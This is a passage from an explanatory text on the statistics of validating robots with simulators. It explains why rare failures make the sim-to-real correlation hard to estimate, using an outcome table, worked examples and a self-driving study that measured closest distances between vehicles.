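For rare failures, ρ² is approximately the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, multiplied by the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality. If a simulator reproduces 90% of real failures, but only one in ten of its simulated failures also happens in reality, then ρ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and using the simulator reduces the number of real trials needed by only 9%.

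Estimating these shares requires failures. The table shows five possible results from 1,000 pairs.

| Both fail | Only the real robot fails | Only the simulated robot fails | Both succeed | Measured correlation | Apparent saving (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 998 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 997 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 996 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 998 | undefined | unknown |
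| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | undefined | unknown |

In the first three rows, the real robot and the simulated one each fail twice in 1,000 runs. The apparent saving ranges from none to total, depending on whether those failures coincide. In the second row, the simulator reproduced one of two real failures, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of real failures it reproduces in general runs from 1.3% to 98.7%.

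In the last two rows the real robot never fails, so the correlation is undefined. A method that is valid for every simulator must allow for a simulator whose failures are unrelated to the real robot's. After 1,000 real successes with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the real failure rate, and in general the simulated runs cannot lower that bound.

Even for more common failures, the correlation is hard to estimate precisely. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that several hundred pairs are needed to tell two correlations apart. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows how to plan the number of labelled samples from the share of variance that a predictor explains, but for rare failures an engineer would have to guess that share.

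Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the engineer wants a standard error of half that rate. Using real trials alone, the engineer would need 4 million. If the correlation between simulated and real outcomes were known to be 0.99, about 80,000 pairs of simulated and real trials would be enough. But there is a 92% chance that 80,000 pairs contain no real failure, in which case they provide no evidence that the correlation is 0.99. Without a known correlation, the 80,000 real successes provide an upper bound on the failure rate of about 37 in a million.

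Continuous measurements avoid part of this problem, because every run contributes to the correlation. Luo and colleagues measured how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections, both in real drives and in a simulator that reconstructs each scene from its driving log. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 781 additional simulated runs, 138 pairs of real and simulated drives estimated the average closest distance as precisely as 807 real drives would have. That average was about 10 metres, and it does not determine how often the distance falls to zero. They leave measures of extreme outcomes to future work.
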